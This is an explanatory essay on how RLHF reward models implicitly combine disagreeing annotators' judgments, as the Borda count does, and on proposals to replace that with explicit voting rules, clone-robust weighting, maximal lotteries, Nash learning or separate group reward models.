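# Should Explicit Voting Rules Replace Implicit Aggregation in Reward Models?

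## How a reward model combines many people's judgments

A large language model first learns by predicting text, but this alone does not make it reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore train it further on human preferences. They show paid or invited *annotators* pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each annotator prefers, and adjust the model toward the preferred kind. In the best-known method of this type, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the annotators' choices to fit a *reward model*, a learned function that gives each response to a prompt a single score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

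Annotators often disagree. Given two answers to a question about gun control, one annotator may prefer the answer that takes a side and another the answer that lays out the dispute. The reward model still gives each answer one score. In standard practice, that score comes from fitting one function to all the annotators' comparisons at once, and no person decides how to settle the disagreement. Under idealized conditions, this procedure matches the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda described in eighteenth-century France.

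Engineers do not usually think of the fitting step as a vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual view, which treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy readings of a common truth. That view seems right for a question about arithmetic, where a dissenting annotator has probably made a mistake that more data will average out. It fits the gun control case badly, because more data will only give a more precise estimate of the split.

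### From a comparison to a trained model

RLHF starts with a prompt, which can be a single question or a conversation so far. The language model generates two responses, and an annotator marks the better one. Some developers ask for a ranking of several responses and then break the ranking into pairs. Either way, the dataset is a list of triples, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$.

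Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, on which the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $z$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a chance of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The developer then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the loss

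$$L(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right)}\Big).$$

Each comparison contributes one term, which is close to zero when the preferred response scores much higher and grows when the other response scores higher. In practice, $r$ is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number.

No term in this sum depends on who made the comparison. If twelve annotators prefer one response and eleven prefer the other, twelve terms push the scores in one direction and eleven push them in the opposite direction. The sum would be the same if one person had answered twenty-three times with the same split.

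With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the *policy*, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, the training objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The expectation is the average score of the policy's responses. The second part penalizes drift from $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the model before this stage, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores despite this penalty. If nothing except this objective limits the policy, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each response by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. High-scoring responses become more likely, and a large $\beta$ can turn a small difference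 in score into a large difference in behaviour.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). This approach still has to combine annotators' judgments. *Aggregation*, a chapter in Stanford's online textbook on learning from human preferences, derives the same voting rule for DPO as for the reward model.

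### Twenty-three annotators and three responses

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 people and three options. We can treat the people as annotators and the options as three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt.

| Number of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
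| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

These rankings are *ordinal* data because they record only which response an annotator prefers. *Cardinal* data would also record how strongly the annotator prefers it. The table would look the same whether the nine annotators who put B first cared intensely or barely at all.

RLHF works from comparisons between pairs of responses. A beats B by 12 annotators to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, known in social choice theory (the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision) as a *majority cycle*. One natural idea is to pick the *Condorcet winner*, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others in a head-to-head comparison. There is no Condorcet winner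 here because each response loses to one of the others.

We can fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to all 69 comparisons, three from each annotator. Only differences between scores matter, so we fix their average at zero. The scores are then about −0.17 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.12 for C. The model therefore ranks C above B and B above A, although majorities prefer B to C and A to B. Scores cannot reproduce a cycle, so any set of scores must contradict at least one majority, and these contradict two.

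The gaps look tiny, but policy training can widen them. Suppose the base model produces only these three responses, each equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives A 28% of the time, B 35% and C 37%. With $\beta = 10$, the shares become 3%, 35% and 62%, and with $\beta = 50$, the policy gives C about 95% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that optimization can magnify an aggregation error that looked minor in the reward model.

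The gap of 0.29 between C and A reflects how the 23 annotators divided, not how strongly any of them felt. The scores were fitted only to the annotators' choices, but they are easy to misread as cardinal data because they are numbers.

### The Borda theorem

C comes out on top because the fitted scores put the options in the same order as the *Borda count*, which ranks options by how often they beat the others, summed over all voters. With three options, a voter gives 2 points to the first choice, 1 to the second and none to the last, or one point for each option beaten. In the example, A gets 20 points, B 24 and C 25.

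The theorem concerns a single prompt. It assumes that the data cover every pair of candidate responses equally often, that there is enough data for sampling error to vanish, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Under these assumptions, the scores that minimize the Bradley-Terry loss rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count.

The proof takes a few lines. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

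$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\, \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero. Working it out, with $P(z \succ y) = 1 - P(y \succ z)$, gives for every response $y$

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$ divided by the number of annotators, and the left-hand side is the fitted model's prediction of that quantity. Let $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$, where the sum runs over all responses, including $y$. When $t = r(y)$, the term for $y$ is $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so $f(r(y))$ equals the Borda count of $y$ divided by the number of annotators, plus one half. Since $f$ is the same for every response and strictly increasing, one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

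The equation in the middle of the proof also shows how the fit can override majorities. The fitted scores must match each response's total, but they can be wrong about individual contests as long as the errors cancel within each total. In the example, they imply that A beats B 44% of the time, when the true share is 52%, and that C beats B 51% of the time, when the true share is 43%.

This can happen without a majority cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a case in which 60% of choices favour $a$ over $b$, 60% favour $a$ over $c$, and 90% favour $b$ over $c$, which makes $a$ the Condorcet winner. The Borda count still puts $b$ first, because $b$'s large win over $c$ outweighs its smaller loss to $a$, so a reward model fitted to these choices would give $b$ the highest score.

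The result predates language models. Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, derived the central equation in 1929 while working out how to rate players from incomplete tournaments. According to David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, statisticians overlooked his paper until the mid-1960s. By then, Bradley and Terry in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957 had independently rediscovered the equation. Halpern and colleagues point out that all of these versions assumed that the Bradley-Terry model generates the choices. Under that assumption, each option has one true strength and there is no conflict to settle, so the Borda ranking is the ranking by strength. The proof above does not use this assumption, so it applies to 23 people who want different things. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues,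 2009) with the statement closest to the modern one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to RLHF and interpreted it more broadly. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator had in mind, or a passing lapse of attention. The theorem covers all of these, so if annotators apply different criteria, a pooled reward model also combines those criteria by a Borda-style vote. Later papers, including *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), prove the result again in their own notation.

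### Other rules pick other winners

C wins under Borda's rule because it is widely acceptable. Only four of the 23 annotators rank it last, against eight for B and eleven for A, though it also has the fewest first choices, with six. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and they repeat the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Whether that is a fault surely depends on the prompt. A response that few annotators object to sounds more attractive for medical advice than for a poem.

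Conitzer and colleagues apply two other well-known rules to the same rankings. *Instant runoff* repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its ballots to their next choice. C is removed first, four of its six ballots go to A and two to B, and A wins by 12 to 11. *Ranked pairs* uses the majority contests between pairs of options and, where they form a cycle, drops the one with the narrowest margin. Here that is A's win over B, by one annotator, so B wins, with C second and A last.

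| Rule | Resulting order | Majorities the order overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda count (and the pooled reward model) | C, B, A | A over B (12–11), B over C (13–10) |
| Instant runoff | A, B, C | C over A (15–8) |
| Ranked pairs | B, C, A | A over B (12–11) |

The same 23 people, with the same opinions, can end up with any of the three responses depending on the rule, and none of the three outcomes looks absurd. Someone who dislikes overriding majorities will tend to prefer ranked pairs, and someone who wants few annotators to end up with their last choice will tend to prefer Borda. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that no method can satisfy every reasonable demand at once, so arguments about rules tend to be about which demands matter most. This example was constructed so that the rules would give different results, and the choice of rule will matter much less where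 annotators largely agree.

Some developers already depart from the Borda count, perhaps without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several judgments on each pair, keep only the majority's answer as the label, and treat the minority's answers as noise. A reward model fitted to those labels follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, C's margin of seven over A now counts the same as A's margin of one over B. Each response wins one contest and loses one, so all three tie under the Copeland rule and receive equal fitted scores.

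Changing the rule does not always require new data. Siththaranjan and colleagues ask which rules a developer could compute using only the share of annotators who prefer each response in each pair. The Borda count, the Copeland rule and ranked pairs all qualify; ranked pairs needs only the margin of preference in each pair. Instant runoff cannot be computed this way because it depends on which response each annotator ranks first, and that cannot be determined from anonymous pairwise choices.

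### Where the idealization gives way

The theorem describes a reward model that no developer has ever trained, and its conditions fail in different ways.

The mildest problem is that a best-fitting set of scores may not exist. If every annotator prefers one response to all the others, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score grows without limit. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives Ford's condition for avoiding this, which is that however the options are split into two groups, some option in each group must beat some option in the other at least once. The 23 annotators' judgments easily satisfy it. For data that don't, Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite without changing the Borda ranking.

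Uneven sampling of pairs is a bigger problem for the theorem. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which restates the theorem for public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes, explicitly warns that it may not hold when some pairs come up more often than others. Halpern and colleagues show that if the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from one source, such as the language model itself, the fitted scores follow a weighted Borda count. A response's standing is then its chance of beating a response drawn at random from that source, so beating a common response counts for more than beating a rare one.

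In the example, changing how often the source produces each response changes the winner, even though the annotators' opinions stay the same. When the source produces A, B and C equally often, C wins. If it produces A only 20% of the time and B and C 40% each, C's big win over A counts for less and B comes first. If it produces B 80% of the time, A 15% and C 5%, A wins because its narrow victory over B counts for more. The voting rule therefore depends, in effect, partly on the language model that generated the candidates. The same dependence makes the scores sensitive to near-duplicate responses.

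In the example, all 23 annotators rank all three responses, but annotators of a large dataset each see only a small part of it, and different people see different parts. As *Aggregation* notes, a response's effective Borda score then depends on who judged which pair, and annotation projects may oversample long or controversial responses. A real reward model also cannot set each score independently, because one set of parameters produces them all, so the match with the Borda count can fail.

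Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory in experiments. In a synthetic test with a single hidden variable, the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average of the underlying utilities, as the theorem predicts. The second experiment used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, into three reward models, one trained on the helpfulness judgments, one on the harmlessness judgments, and one on both. They then tested each model on pairs made of a safe response and a "jailbroken" one, meaning a harmful response obtained with a trick prompt. The helpfulness model scored the jailbroken response higher on 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 25.1% for the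 model trained on both.

Harmlessness gave way on a quarter of those prompts because of the pooling, not because anyone had decided it should. I would not treat this result as a test of the Borda theorem itself, since the experiment did not compute Borda counts for these responses.

The experiment was also partly staged. In the original dataset, the prompt indicated which criterion applied, and the pooled model scored responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to ordinary ones by helpfulness. To hide the criterion, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. Pooling, then, does the least harm where the prompt reveals why annotators differ. Elsewhere it settles conflicts without information about their cause, including when two people want different answers to the same question.

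### Implicit and explicit aggregation

The pooled reward model performs *implicit aggregation*, settling disagreement as a by-product of fitting one function to everyone's comparisons. *Explicit aggregation* settles disagreement by a rule that someone states, chooses for reasons and applies as a separate step. The two may use the same rule but differ in how it came to apply. For example, a developer who compared the options, decided that broad acceptability matters most and adopted the Borda count would also pick C, but could explain that choice to the thirteen annotators who prefer B to C.

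Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to make such decisions openly. Other researchers would rather fit separate reward models to groups that disagree, or let the public vote on written principles and train the model to follow them. The opposing arguments are that developers should keep the pooled reward model, and that annotators are not voters because their job is to apply a standard rather than express what they want.

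## The case for choosing a voting rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that a pooled reward model already settles disagreement even if developers never think about aggregation, so developers can only decide whether to pick the rule themselves. Their paper describes the usual method as "rather intransparent or flawed".

Suppose an annotator who prefers B to C asks why the chatbot answers with C. A developer with a pooled reward model can show the loss function and the comparisons, but can't use them to explain why broad acceptability should outweigh a majority. A developer who had announced a voting rule beforehand could show the tally and the reasons for the rule, and the annotator could check the result by hand. The annotator might still object, but the argument would then be about the rule.

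Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who co-wrote the paper, makes this point from an engineer's perspective in the Interconnects newsletter post *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*. He thinks the reward model is a neglected place to audit training, because when a developer claims to have a model of human preferences, people can ask how it came to represent them. He also admits that he did not know until a workshop in December 2023 that whole subfields of economics studied the problem.

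### The expected gains

Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled approach to make the system fairer and more broadly inclusive, make feedback on factual questions more accurate, and make the result more widely accepted. They ran no experiments to test these benefits. For accuracy, they cite a literature on "epistemic democracy", which studies voting as a way to settle questions of fact. For fairness and acceptance, they offer only arguments. The example with 23 people proves that voting rules can produce different results, but it can't show that people are better off under one of them.

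Fairness and accuracy also seem to depend more on who takes part than on the voting rule. A more diverse group of annotators would overlook fewer things even if the developer pooled their comparisons as usual. Acceptance is more closely tied to stating the rule, since people can hardly endorse a rule they have never seen, but they may also reject it once they see it. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which voters preferred whichever rule helped their own candidate. If annotators behave the same way, publishing the rule may mainly give those who lose under it something specific to object to.

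Conitzer and colleagues also consider the worry that feedback from diverse people will make a system behave inconsistently. They reply that social choice theory has long studied how naive aggregation produces majority cycles and contradictory conclusions, and offers tools for preventing both. They caution that it will take significant research to learn what effects these methods have.

### Adding a vote to training

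Their simplest design changes only one step of RLHF. The developer asks a jury, rather than one annotator, to rank several responses to a prompt. The developer then merges the jurors' rankings into one collective ranking, using a formula called a *social welfare function*, and fits the reward model to that ranking.

If the 23 annotators form the jury and the developer chooses ranked pairs, the merged ranking is B, C, A. The reward model then receives three comparisons for this prompt: B over C, B over A, and C over A. B wins both of its comparisons, so it should get the highest score.

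The jury makes labelling more expensive, because 23 rankings that could have covered 23 prompts now cover one. Merging the rankings also discards information about how divided the jury was. The reward model is trained to score C above A without the 15 to 8 margin, and to score B above A even though A beat B by 12 to 11. The gaps between the fitted scores no longer reflect the annotators' split, and instead depend on the developer's penalty on large scores and on what the model has learned from other prompts.

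No jury can rank the responses to every question users will ask, so Conitzer and colleagues also sketch *simulated collective choice*, in which a model predicts the votes. The developer records some features of each annotator along with their judgments, and trains a model to predict how a person with given features would rate a response. The developer then generates many sets of features that together represent the people the system will affect. For each prompt, the model predicts how each simulated person would rate the candidate responses, and a voting rule selects a winner.

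The developer can hold these simulated votes during training, collect the winning responses, and train the language model to imitate them. This replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. Alternatively, the system can hold a vote each time a user asks something. It generates many candidate responses, predicts their ratings, and returns the winner. The language model then needs no training on preferences. The voting rule could also select several responses, which the chatbot would present as a list of typical answers.

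Voting at the time of use would let a developer change the rule without retraining anything. It would also take a lot of computation, since ten candidate responses and 500 simulated people require 5,000 predicted ratings for each prompt. These ratings are guesses about people who never saw the responses. Anyone could inspect the rule, but checking the votes would require checking the model that predicted them. Conitzer and colleagues present all of these designs as proposals and report no tests of them.

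### Near-duplicate responses

The strongest complaint against the Borda count concerns nearly identical responses. Suppose 55 people prefer X to Y and 45 prefer Y to X, so X wins. Now add Y′, a slightly worse copy of Y that everyone ranks just below Y.

| Response | Points from the 55 who prefer X | Points from the 45 who prefer Y | Borda total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Y | 55 | 90 | 145 |
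| Y′ | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Y now wins easily, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Y gains 100 points from the copy, because all 100 people rank Y above it, while X gains only 55. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these rankings implies that Y beats X 63% of the time, but only 45% of people rank Y above X. Instant runoff and ranked pairs still choose X.

A rule has *independence of clones* if adding a copy like Y′ never changes which of the other options wins. The Borda count lacks this property because an inferior copy helps the original option. Picking the option with the most first choices also lacks it, but under that rule copies hurt the original. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its vote splits into two groups of 26% and the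 Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reports the same reversal in a trained language model. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2b, a small Google model, on 2,048 synthetic comparisons between colour names. Three-fifths of the simulated population preferred blue to red, and RLHF taught the model to answer "blue" almost every time. After they added green, which everyone ranked directly below red, RLHF taught the model to answer "red" almost every time. The paper presents this as an irrelevant option changing the outcome, but the rankings have the same structure as those of X, Y and Y′.

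Near-duplicates are probably much more common among chatbot responses than among candidates for office. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model's responses to one prompt tend to be paraphrased, reordered or padded versions of a few substantive answers. The developer's sampling and filtering partly determine how many versions of each answer end up in the data.

Adding a copy of an answer can change the result even if the copy is no worse than the original. Suppose the developer in the running example adds B′, a paraphrase of B, and annotators asked to compare B with B′ split evenly. The Borda totals become 32 for A, 35 for C, and 35.5 each for B and B′, so C loses its lead to B and B′.

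### Weighting responses by how distinct they are

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward fitting is sensitive to near-duplicate responses and propose a fix. They require that two sufficiently similar responses receive almost the same score, and that adding one of them to the data barely change the scores of the responses already there.

To achieve this, they treat responses as points in a space where similar responses lie close together. Each response $y$ gets a weight $w(y)$, the share of the space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other candidate. They then minimize

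$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

The first sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with each comparison weighted by the distinctness of the two responses, and the second penalizes large scores. The fitted scores rank responses by a weighted win rate, in which a win over a response with low distinctness adds little.

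In the running example, suppose A, B and C each start with a third of the space. Adding B′ splits B's third equally between the two copies, giving each a weight of one-sixth. Together they have the same weight as B had alone, and C ranks first again.

Even with the repair, Y ranks above X in the earlier example. If X has a weight of one-half and Y and Y′ have one-quarter each, X's weighted win rate is 52.5% and Y's is 60%, counting each response as tied with itself. The proof assumes that annotators' judgments change gradually with the distance between responses, so a choice between two nearly identical responses is close to a coin flip. The example violates this assumption because everyone notices the small flaw in Y′, so Y still gets credit for a unanimous win over a near-copy of itself.

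Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test on the prompt "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both to write the descriptions and to play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard fitting gave the highest average score to romance on the original data, and to art after they added near-copies. With the weighted loss, adding the near-copies hardly changed the average scores. Copies can therefore change a reward model's ranking of topics, but the researchers built the dataset to show this and draw no conclusion about how often it happens in practice.

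The results also depend on how a developer measures distance. Procaccia and colleagues used numerical representations of the text, known as *embeddings*, from another OpenAI model. They treated the whole space as a high-dimensional cube, most of which presumably corresponds to no text that anyone would write, and report similar results for other choices of space. An embedding may still place "take two tablets" near "take twenty tablets", though annotators would judge those very differently. As Halpern and colleagues note, the method spares a developer from detecting duplicates but requires them to specify when two responses count as close. A developer can state that choice openly too, but annotators would find it much harder to check than a vote count.

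### Maximal lotteries

A voting rule can handle the majority cycle in the running example by assigning a probability to each response instead of choosing one. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s.

To compare two lotteries, draw one response from each and take the *margin*, the number of annotators who prefer the first response minus the number who prefer the second. A's margin over B is 1, B's over C is 3, and C's over A is 7. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Its expected margin against each response is

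$$\begin{aligned}
\text{against A:}\quad & \tfrac{7}{11}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{11}(7) = 0,\\
\text{against B:}\quad & \tfrac{3}{11}(1) + \tfrac{1}{11}(-3) = 0,\\
\text{against C:}\quad & \tfrac{3}{11}(-7) + \tfrac{7}{11}(3) = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

No response beats the lottery on average, so no mixture of responses can beat it either.

In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Oddly, if C beat A by more, B's share would rise and C's would fall. B would gain because A is the only response that beats it, and A would lose more heavily to C. C, the Borda winner, gets the smallest share because the margin between A and B is the smallest of the three.

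If some response is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it a probability of 1, so X wins with or without Y′. Adding exact copies of an answer never changes the total probability shared by that answer and its copies. But Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate copies can shift the lottery no matter how close they are to the original, because a tiny difference can change which side wins a nearly tied contest, and the lottery depends on which side wins.

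### Nash learning from human feedback

With three responses, the lottery can be computed in a few lines of algebra. A language model can produce far too many responses for that, so Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train the policy toward the lottery. They replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. A preference model can represent a majority cycle, which a single score per response cannot. It also depends less on which responses the developer sampled, because it learns to compare each pair directly instead of scoring a response by its record against the others in the data.

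The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. The formula describes a game in which each player chooses a policy and tries to produce the preferred response. Its solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. For one prompt, with a finite set of responses and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the equilibrium policy is the maximal lottery. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) gives the reason: the payoffs in the two games are related by a positive affine transformation, meaning that one set is the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted.

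In training, the current policy generates one response and an opponent generates another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the policy's response. The opponent can be a blend of the current policy and the starting model, or an average of past versions of the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes an adjustable blend that ranges from pure self-play to play against the starting model. The target of a real training run is therefore a compromise between the lottery and the model's earlier behaviour.

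Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference from RLHF with three types of people in almost equal numbers, whose preferences among three responses form a cycle. A reward model scores one response slightly higher, and RLHF produces only that response. A tiny change in the mix of people can make RLHF switch entirely to another response. The equilibrium policy gives each response about a third of the time and shifts only slightly as the mix changes.

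The colour experiments in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* support this on a small scale. When preferences formed a three-way cycle, RLHF converged on green, while a method related to Nash learning produced each colour about a third of the time. The model trained with that method also kept answering "blue" when the researchers added green to the choice between blue and red. The experiments used one-word answers and simulated people with known preferences, so they show that the training method can find the lottery in a very easy case. Halpern and colleagues also report guarantees about average welfare, which depend on further assumptions about how people choose.

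### What a lottery means for a chatbot

Language models already sample their responses at random, so a lottery needs no new mechanism when the model responds. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that randomness may even be fairer on controversial questions, where any single answer leaves out considerations that matter to one side. But many developers make the model favour its most likely outputs to improve reliability, which would weaken the lottery. If a developer did this strongly enough, the model in the running example would produce B every time.

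With the full lottery, two users who ask the same question would get different answers about half the time. That may be fine if they ask for a poem, but if they ask about a drug dose, some users would get, purely by chance, an answer that most annotators thought worse.

If the users resemble the 23 annotators, the lottery gives 37% of them their first choice and 37% their last. If the chatbot always gives C, the Borda winner, 26% get their first choice and only 17% their last. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding bad outcomes has good reason to keep C.

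A lottery also doesn't give each group its share. If users split 55–45 between X and Y, the maximal lottery always picks X, and users who prefer Y never see it, even if they ask again. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies systems that offer users several answers at once and proves that drawing all of them from the Nash learning policy falls short of the paper's standard for serving diverse users. A policy designed to produce a varied set of answers does better.

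### Choosing the rule

A developer persuaded by these arguments still has to choose between ranked pairs, a lottery, a weighted Borda count and many other rules. Experts can't settle the choice because, as Berker and colleagues note, social choice theorists don't agree on a best rule. The choice is also open to abuse, since a developer who has seen the 23 rankings can pick a rule that makes A, B or C win, then defend that rule with respectable arguments.

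Berker and colleagues propose choosing the rule by a procedure fixed in advance. Their procedure, *Aggregation by Consistency*, randomly splits the evaluators into two groups and applies each candidate rule to each group separately. For each rule, it counts the pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders, with a tie counting as half. It repeats this over many random splits and selects the rule with the least average disagreement. The idea is that a good rule should give much the same result if the developer recruits different evaluators.

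In one of their examples, a third of the voters rank the options a, b, c, another third a, c, b, and the rest b, c, a. Counting first choices gives the clear order a, b, c, and most random halves of the voters come close to reproducing it. Counting last choices gives a three-way tie, so the order in each half is mostly chance. The procedure therefore selects the rule that counts first choices.

A rule that ignores the votes and always returns the same ranking would score well on consistency, so the developer first has to limit the list to acceptable rules. Some properties shared by every rule on the list also hold for the whole procedure. For example, if every rule elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, the procedure does too. But even if no rule on the list would ever lower an option because some people ranked it higher, the procedure might, since the changed rankings can lead it to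 select a different rule. Berker and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid this risk if it treats voters equally and responds symmetrically when everyone's ranking is reversed, though they found it rare in their data.

They tested the procedure on synthetic rankings, peer reviews, city elections and sports results. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule gave identical rankings in both halves of every split they tried, but the rule varied between elections. Instant runoff, which all those cities used, was the least consistent rule in some of the elections. They motivate the work partly by RLHF, where a limited set of annotators stands in for a much larger public, but their main tests include no data from language model training. To try the procedure, a developer would need to know which annotator made each judgment, because the method splits the annotators into groups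 rather than splitting their comparisons.

Consistency addresses the luck of who took part, but people also disagree about voting rules for other reasons. A rule that always sides with a large majority will give stable results however badly it treats everyone else. The procedure also might not lead developers away from current practice. When Berker and colleagues applied it to more than 1,600 proposals for time on a radio telescope, each ranked against others by ten reviewers, the Borda count was among the most consistent rules they tried.

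## The case for separate reward models for separate groups

A voting rule can treat every annotator equally on each prompt and still leave the same people outvoted every time. If 80% of annotators prefer one style of answer and 20% prefer another, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries both choose the majority's style on every prompt. Several researchers therefore propose learning what each group prefers and combining the groups' scores with a formula that can protect the smaller group.

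The developer divides the annotators into groups, either by traits they declare, such as nationality, or by clustering their answers. The developer then fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, so every response gets one score per group. A social welfare function combines these scores into a single number, and the developer trains the policy to make that number high.

### Average, minimum and product

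Let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population and $r_g(y)$ its score for response $y$. Three formulas recur in this literature:

$$U(y) = \sum_g w_g\, r_g(y), \qquad M(y) = \min_g r_g(y), \qquad N(y) = \prod_g r_g(y).$$

The *utilitarian* rule, $U$, averages the groups' scores, weighted by group size. *Maximin*, $M$, uses the lowest score any group gives a response. The *Nash product*, $N$, multiplies the scores, which only makes sense if none of them is negative.

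Suppose one group contains 80% of people and the other 20%, and they score two responses as follows.

| Response | Score from the 80% | Score from the 20% | Average | Lowest | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.42 |

The average picks P, while maximin and the Nash product pick Q. Switching from P to Q raises each minority member's score by twice as much as it lowers each majority member's, but the majority has four times as many people. The Nash product protects the minority less strongly than maximin does. If the minority scored P at 0.5, the product would favour P, by 0.50 to 0.42, but maximin would still favour Q. Maximin also ignores group sizes, so it would choose Q even if the minority were one person in a thousand.

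Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, connect the average and the minimum with one adjustable rule. For $N$ people with scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

This formula becomes the average as $\alpha$ approaches zero and the minimum as $\alpha$ falls toward minus infinity. In the example, P still wins at $\alpha = -1$, by 0.70 to 0.68, but Q wins at $\alpha = -2$, by 0.68 to 0.59. A developer can thus state in a single number how much extra weight the worst-off people get, but has to choose that number on other grounds.

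### Learning who belongs together

Declared traits may have little to do with how people judge a chatbot. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers the groups from the comparisons instead. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The developer then assigns each annotator to the group whose model best predicts their choices, refits each model to its members' comparisons, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. This works only if each annotator has judged enough pairs to show which group they belong to.

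To train the policy, the developer calculates its average score under each group's reward model, finds the group with the lowest average, and updates the policy toward that group's preferences. The developer then repeats the process, since another group may now have the lowest average. The averages cover all prompts, so a group can do badly on the few questions it cares about and still never have the lowest average.

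Chakraborty and colleagues justify the method with what they call an impossibility result. It shows that a policy trained on one pooled reward model must fall short of a group's own ideal policy, and that the gap grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. This is a real drawback of pooling, but any single policy, including one trained by maximin, will disappoint groups that want different things.

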